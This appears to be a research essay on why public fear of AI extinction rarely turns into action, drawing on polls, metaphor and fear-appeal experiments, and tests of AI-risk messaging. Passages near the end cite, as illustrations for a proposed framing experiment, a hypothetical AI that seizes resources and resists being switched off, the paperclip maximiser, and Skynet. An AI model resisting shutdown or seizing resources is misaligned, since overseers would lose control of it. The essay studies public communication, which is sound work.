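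Still, the same pattern appears among individual Americans. In 2023, YouGov found that 63 percent of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 percent of people who never used them. In the late 2024 round, concern was 36 percent overall but 49 percent among people who said they knew a great deal about AI. Unfamiliarity with AI therefore explains the fear poorly. Using AI may persuade people that it is powerful, or people who follow the subject may both use it more and read more warnings.

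### Why so few people march

On 28 February 2026, about 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. PauseAI, one of the march's two organisers, called it the largest ever protest specifically about AI safety. SmarterArticles contrasts this turnout with the majority who say AI may destroy humanity, and asks what such a belief can really mean.

The contrast is striking but slightly unfair. The march took place six months before the September warnings, and the essay appeared only five weeks after them, which is little time to build a movement. Still, polls had shown widespread concern since 2023, so the gap needs explaining.

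The polls may explain part of this. If a quarter of people will call an alien invasion somewhat likely, some of those who say the same about AI are agreeing with the pollster rather than saying what they believe. The questions in the table also set no date. Many people may have the distant future in mind, as the students in Budapest did, which would give them little reason to change their plans now.

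Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives. He compares the issue to abortion. Polls showed that ending *Roe v. Wade* would be unpopular, but how badly it would hurt Republicans became clear only after it happened. The magazine found some support for this in its own results. Voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI. If Jain is right, a disaster that people survive could quickly turn concern into action.

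Others think people believe the warnings but avoid thinking about them. Oliver (2026), in *If AI could destroy us, why aren’t we screaming?*, writes that some threats are so big that "we simply act as if they aren't there". People can also feel this fear privately. Shammas (2026), in *Parents confront a new fear*, describes a mother who read the warnings on her phone after taking her children to school and stopped dead in the street. A poll would record her concern, but protest turnout would not. Avoidance is hard to test as an explanation, because someone who avoids a fear may behave the same way as someone who doesn't have it.

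People may also doubt that acting would help, since those with no faith in the government have little reason to lobby it. Two-thirds of Americans told CBS News that government policy certainly or probably would not ensure AI is used appropriately. In the Fox News poll of January 2026, only 36 percent of voters were confident that the federal government could regulate AI properly.

Finally, AI is useful. In Yahoo's poll, 85 percent of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. A user who gave them up would lose that help without noticeably reducing the danger, so someone can sensibly keep using a chatbot while hoping that governments will restrain the companies. This explains why there is no boycott, but not why so few of the voters who expect extinction name AI as a priority, since they could do that without giving anything up.

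That result from The Argument best fits the view that the belief is shallow or that people think the danger is far off. If they were terrified but felt powerless, more of them would probably at least tell a pollster that the issue mattered.

Far more Americans expect nuclear weapons to end humanity than expect AI to, and few of them march about it now either. But in June 1982 about a million people gathered in New York to demand a freeze on nuclear arms. Their demand was simple, and nuclear weapons had already destroyed two cities. Opponents of superintelligence now have a simple demand too, in the bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar. If worried people stay at home because they distrust government, a real chance of passing such a bill should bring some of them out. It would make much less difference to people who think the danger is a century away.

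## Whether different messages change minds

Many people who fear AI do little about it, according to polls, but only experiments can show whether a different message would have led them to do more. The best-known experiments on how a single image affects people's views were about crime.

### Beasts and viruses

In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a paragraph about rising crime in an invented city called Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half that it was a virus infecting the city. The crime figures were identical in both versions. When asked what Addison should do, 74 percent of the beast group favoured enforcement, such as more police or tougher sentences, compared with 56 percent of the virus group. The others favoured social reforms, such as better schools, or looking for the causes of crime.

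These remedies matched the ones people suggested for the literal threats. The researchers had separately asked 28 people how to deal with a real beast or virus in a city. People wanted to hunt the beast down, but to trace the virus to its source and stop it spreading.

In another experiment the two versions differed by a single word, and the gap was nearly as large (71 percent against 54). The word had an effect only when it was part of the description of crime. When people thought of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading about Addison, their answers did not differ. The metaphor's position also seemed to matter, since it affected which aspect of crime people chose to look into when it appeared in the opening sentence but not when it appeared in the last.

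Only 3 percent of the students said the metaphor had affected their answer, and most pointed to the crime figures. If images of AI work the same way, people can't reliably report whether *The Terminator* has influenced them. The students in Budapest who denied any influence from science fiction may have been influenced without noticing it.

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, then ran four similar experiments, one in Dutch and three in English, and found no effect of the metaphor in any of them, even the largest, which had 1,026 people. They added a neutral version, "Crime is a problem", which the original experiments had lacked. They also tried removing phrases such as "regain its strength", which might have kept readers thinking of a beast or a virus through the rest of the paragraph.

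In the two experiments that asked for people's preferences before and after reading, support for enforcement rose whatever the wording. Steen and colleagues concluded that reading about crime was itself enough to cause the rise. But they asked about the country's ten largest cities beforehand and about the city in the text afterwards, so the change of question may explain part of the rise.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that the scoring was out of date. One of the five remedies was a neighbourhood watch programme with more community outreach. On a scale from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement), Americans rated this remedy 59 in 2011 but 37 in 2014. When it was counted as reform, the beast version raised support for enforcement by about 5 percentage points in Steen and colleagues' largest experiment.

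Rescoring an experiment after seeing the results is risky, because some way of scoring will often produce an effect. A new experiment in the same reply is better evidence, since it left out the ambiguous remedy. In it, 521 people chose between more police patrols and school reform. Among those who read about a beast, 61 percent chose patrols, compared with 53 percent of those who read about a virus.

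The new experiment found a much smaller effect than the original. In 2011 Thibodeau and Boroditsky reported that a metaphor had a larger influence than the difference between Democrats and Republicans. In the new experiment the metaphor made a difference of 8 points, while the parties were 22 points apart. Experiments on other subjects also suggest that metaphors are slightly more persuasive than literal wording on average, though the results vary widely.

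A metaphor can probably change the preferred remedy of a few people in a hundred, though not reliably. This is weak support for the idea that the Terminator or the paperclip maximiser has determined what the public wants done about AI. The effect could be larger for AI than for crime, because most people know less about AI and have been hearing the same comparison for decades, but an experiment about crime in Addison can't show whether it is.

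The crime experiments suggest that an image of AI, if it has any effect, may change which remedy people choose more than how frightened they are. *The Terminator* might lead them to favour keeping AI away from weapons, while the paperclip maximiser might lead them to favour giving AI more careful instructions.

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public for their own metaphors for AI. People often find it hard to say directly what they think of a new technology, and a metaphor may reveal it. Someone who calls AI a tool probably expects to use it, while someone who calls it a thief may be worried about their livelihood. The collected metaphors show which images people already have, but not whether those images influence their opinions, because a person may call AI a thief after deciding, for other reasons, that it threatens their job.

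### Fear works better with a remedy

Much more research exists on frightening messages, mostly from health campaigns. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples totalling more than 27,000 people. On average, frightening messages moved people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the recommended direction by 0.29 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person who got the frightening message ended up further in that direction than about 61 percent of the comparison group.

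Frightening messages worked better when they assured people that they could take the recommended action or that it would help. Messages with such an assurance had an effect size of 0.43 in the 2015 analysis, as quoted in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022). That would put the average person who received one ahead of about two-thirds of the comparison group. Messages without any assurance had a weaker effect but did not backfire.

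Bigsby and Albarracín then separated the two kinds of assurance, using 158 comparisons covering nearly 20,000 people. Telling people that the action works helped (for instance, that a vaccine is the best protection against tetanus), but telling them that they could take it made no difference (for instance, that anyone can easily choose a secure password).

Frightening messages also work better when they ask people to do something once, such as getting vaccinated, than when they ask for a lasting change, such as regular exercise. Their effect on behaviour is less certain than their effect on attitudes and intentions. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found generally favourable effects on the latter two, but only one study had measured behaviour. In that study, adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference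 to how many people got the vaccine.

People who hear an extinction warning have no step like vaccination that they can take to protect their own families from a superintelligence. Jacob Coxon's resignation post did not tell readers what to do. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, implies a remedy, but only governments could enforce it.

Readers can still sign a petition, write to a politician, vote or march. Each helps only if many other people do the same and the law they ask for would work. If the findings about health carry over, campaigners should spend less time explaining how easy it is to contact Congress and more time explaining how a pause could be enforced. They could point out that training the most capable models takes data centres too large to hide easily. The findings may not carry over completely, because a vaccine protects the person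 who gets it even if nobody else gets one.

### Do warnings about AI change opinions?

An experiment with 1,200 Americans gives some support to this advice. Johanna's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes the results, which come from a master's dissertation at Oxford. One randomly chosen group read an article that focused on the dangers of AI, another read a hopeful article about efforts to reduce them, and a third read one that moved from fear to hope. A control group read none of these.

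The frightening article raised people's estimates of the danger most. It increased the share who rated existential risk from AI as extremely high from 2 percent to 9 percent, and it also increased support for a six-month pause in AI development the most. But all three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, and the hopeful one did so at least as much as the frightening one. Readers found the hopeful article more credible and had more faith that regulation would work, which Johanna thinks partly explains its success.

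The dissertation tested many outcomes without firm hypotheses, and Johanna asks readers to treat the results with caution. It also used only one article for each tone, so some other difference between the articles could have produced the results.

The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to make the public more aware of existential risks, has tested real news items. In its *Paper Summary*, 500 Americans and Dutch people estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, both before and after reading an article or watching a video. Their average estimate rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent. In April 2023 the group tested seven more items, each on 50 Americans.

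| News item | Rise in average estimate of extinction (percentage points) | Rise in concern (scale of 0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| *Time*: Yudkowsky calls for AI to be shut down | 11 | 1.3 |
| CNN: Stuart Russell calls for a pause | 9 | 1.5 |
| CNBC: Gary Marcus calls for a six-month pause | 9 | 1.3 |
| *The Economist*: how to stop AI going rogue | About 8 | 1.5 |
| Fox News video: the White House responds to concerns | About 8 | 0.7 |
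| *Time*: why uncontrollable AI looks more likely | About 4 | 1.3 |
| Fox News article: an AI "godfather" on extinction | About 4 | 0.9 |

Both measures rose after every item, but neither test had a control group that answered twice without seeing a warning in between. People may have raised their second answer because the researchers seemed to expect it. Hoes and Gilardi, who had a control group, also found that extinction headlines increased belief in the danger, so the increase is probably real, even if these tests got its size wrong.

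The ranking of the items is less reliable because, with 50 people per item, a few large changes of mind can shift an average a lot. The typical viewer of the CNN interview changed their estimate much less than the average change. The Existential Risk Observatory thinks trusted outlets persuade more, since over 80 percent of participants had some trust in CNN, CNBC, *Time* and *The Economist*, compared with about 58 percent for Fox. But the items also had different speakers, lengths and arguments. The three largest rises in the average estimate came from items that called for a pause or a shutdown, which might mean that a clear remedy makes a warning more believable, or equally that these speakers were more alarming.

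In March 2026, Kestin and Soares surveyed people who came to hear Nate Soares talk about his book at Harvard (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, raised objections for another 35 before the audience asked questions. Of the roughly 180 people present, 89 completed the survey both before and after the event.

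The survey asked for the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming that companies went largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5 percent before Soares spoke to 56.9 percent afterwards. The respondents were not typical members of the public, since they gave the danger about even odds from the start. Most of them (54 of the 89) did not change their answer.

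The change varied with how much people already knew. Nine of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimate and none lowered it, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. Perhaps the experts had heard the arguments before, or took Kestin's objections more seriously. Newcomers may also have felt more pressure to agree with the speaker, who was one of the two people running the survey. The result suggests that an hour of argument can raise interested newcomers' estimates, at least immediately afterwards.

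### Jobs and children before extinction

All of these tests measured opinions, but campaigners need people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to do something about AI, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. It tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the messages and chose the most and the least compelling.

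Jobs came first, followed by children. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, while inequality and mental health did worse. Existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 put it fourth of the six.

This way of asking has an advantage over rating scales, on which people can call every message compelling. But it only ranks the messages against each other, so it doesn't show how many people were persuaded by the jobs messages, which came first, or the extinction messages, which came last. There was also no control group, and nobody had to sign or send anything.

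The survey also assumed that people know what would persuade them. The crime experiments give reason to doubt this, because most readers thought the statistics had influenced them and overlooked the metaphor. Trippenbach and colleagues found a similar gap in their own focus groups, where people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

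Three messages are also a small sample of a theme. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made a patient "doubt what's even real anymore", did very badly. Without it, the mental health theme would have scored about zero, meaning that people chose its messages as best about as often as worst. A different set of extinction messages might also have done better.

A campaign can also succeed without moving the average person. If a message about extinction has no effect on 95 people in 100 but turns the other five into activists, it will come last in a survey like this and still bring out enough people for a march. Trippenbach and colleagues mention that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, but they consider people like themselves unusual.

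They work in campaigning and policy, at the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. This gives them an interest in showing that the choice of message matters, but not in playing down the risk of extinction, which they take seriously. They plan to campaign on nearer harms to win public support for measures such as safety tests before release and independent audits, which could also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They admit that such a campaign might achieve only parental controls on chatbots.

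Trippenbach and colleagues' explanation for why the extinction messages did poorly is less well supported than the result itself. They rely partly on terror management theory, which says that reminders of death make people defensive, so they avoid or reject the message. But the messages about weapons of mass destruction presumably also reminded people of death, and they did better than the extinction messages. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested three of the theory's predictions about when mentioning death should make a frightening message more or less effective, and the evidence supported none of them. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that the theory applies to AI.

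Another part of their explanation fits better, which is that people respond more readily to dangers they can relate to their own lives. Trippenbach and colleagues use this to explain why *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, moved the public although nuclear war is also an existential threat. People had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and millions remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War.

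In September 2026, Coxon's post put extinction at the top of the news, which contradicts Trippenbach and colleagues' earlier conclusion that appeals about diffuse or long-term threats "struggle to capture attention". News coverage doesn't refute their main claim, that extinction messages had not produced sustained mobilisation. Testing that claim would mean counting letters to politicians, donations and new members of campaign groups before and after the post, and checking whether any increase lasted.

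Coxon's resignation and the attack on Hugging Face both made the danger easier to picture, as Trippenbach and colleagues would recommend, so September was not a test of an abstract message either.

Awareness had already been growing. The Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports the share of Americans who name AI when asked to list three possible causes of human extinction. That share was 7 percent in December 2022, 24 percent in December 2025, and 34 percent in a 2026 survey taken before the September warnings. The sample was only 300 people from a paid online panel, and the Observatory doesn't regard the 34 percent as very meaningful on its own. Still, the rise suggests that the summer's incidents had prepared people for Coxon's message.

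### How to test the paperclips and the Terminator

None of these experiments isolates the effect of the paperclip maximiser or the Terminator. The experiments with news items tested whole articles and videos, Johanna varied the tone, and Trippenbach and colleagues varied the subject. Bingaman and colleagues' 2021 experiment with pictures of robots comes closest, but it measured support for AI, not what people thought the danger was.

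A better experiment would give everyone who reads about AI the same short article, except for one sentence. The article would explain that a very capable AI with the wrong goal might take resources people need and resist being switched off, and the sentence that differs would come right after.

| Version | Sentence after the argument |
|---|---|
| No comparison | None |
| Paperclips | "Imagine a machine that wants only to make paperclips and takes everything it can use." |
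| Electricity | "Imagine a machine that wants only to make electricity and takes everything it can use." |
| Terminator | "Imagine Skynet in *The Terminator*, which attacks people when they try to switch it off." |
| Control group | An article on another subject |

The electricity version tests whether paperclips make the danger sound silly. If readers find it more credible than the paperclip version, the choice of object is weakening the warning. If they find both equally absurd, the problem is the idea of a single-minded machine.

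The questions afterwards should cover understanding as well as fear, including whether an AI has to hate people or become conscious to be dangerous, and whether clearer instructions would solve the problem. Readers would then choose among remedies such as better instructions, a ban on AI in weapons, checks on what goals a trained model has learned, and a pause. If the paperclip group chose better instructions more often than the group with no comparison, that would be good evidence that the image itself encourages the mistaken belief that better instructions would solve the problem.

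The dispute over Addison shows that researchers should find out how people currently understand each remedy, and decide how to score answers before collecting any, and that they need large samples. If about half of readers choose a given remedy, an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-percentage-point difference between two versions requires roughly 16 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05², or 1,600, people per version. Steen and colleagues' largest experiment had about 170. Five versions would take 8,000 people, fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited for their three experiments.

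To measure action, the researchers could give each participant a small bonus and let them donate some of it to an organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. They could also show a random half of each group a paragraph on how governments could enforce a pause. If fear of AI works like fear of disease, that paragraph should increase donations most among people who have just read about the danger.

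The hardest problem is that nearly everyone already knows the Terminator. People in the other groups may think of it anyway, so the experiment would measure the effect of a reminder rather than of forty years of films. Researchers could check how often this happens by asking all participants at the end for their own metaphor for AI, as Cheng and colleagues did. The paperclip maximiser is easier to test because fewer people have heard of it. A second survey a month later would show whether readers still remember it, since those who found it funny might do so even after forgetting the rest of the article.
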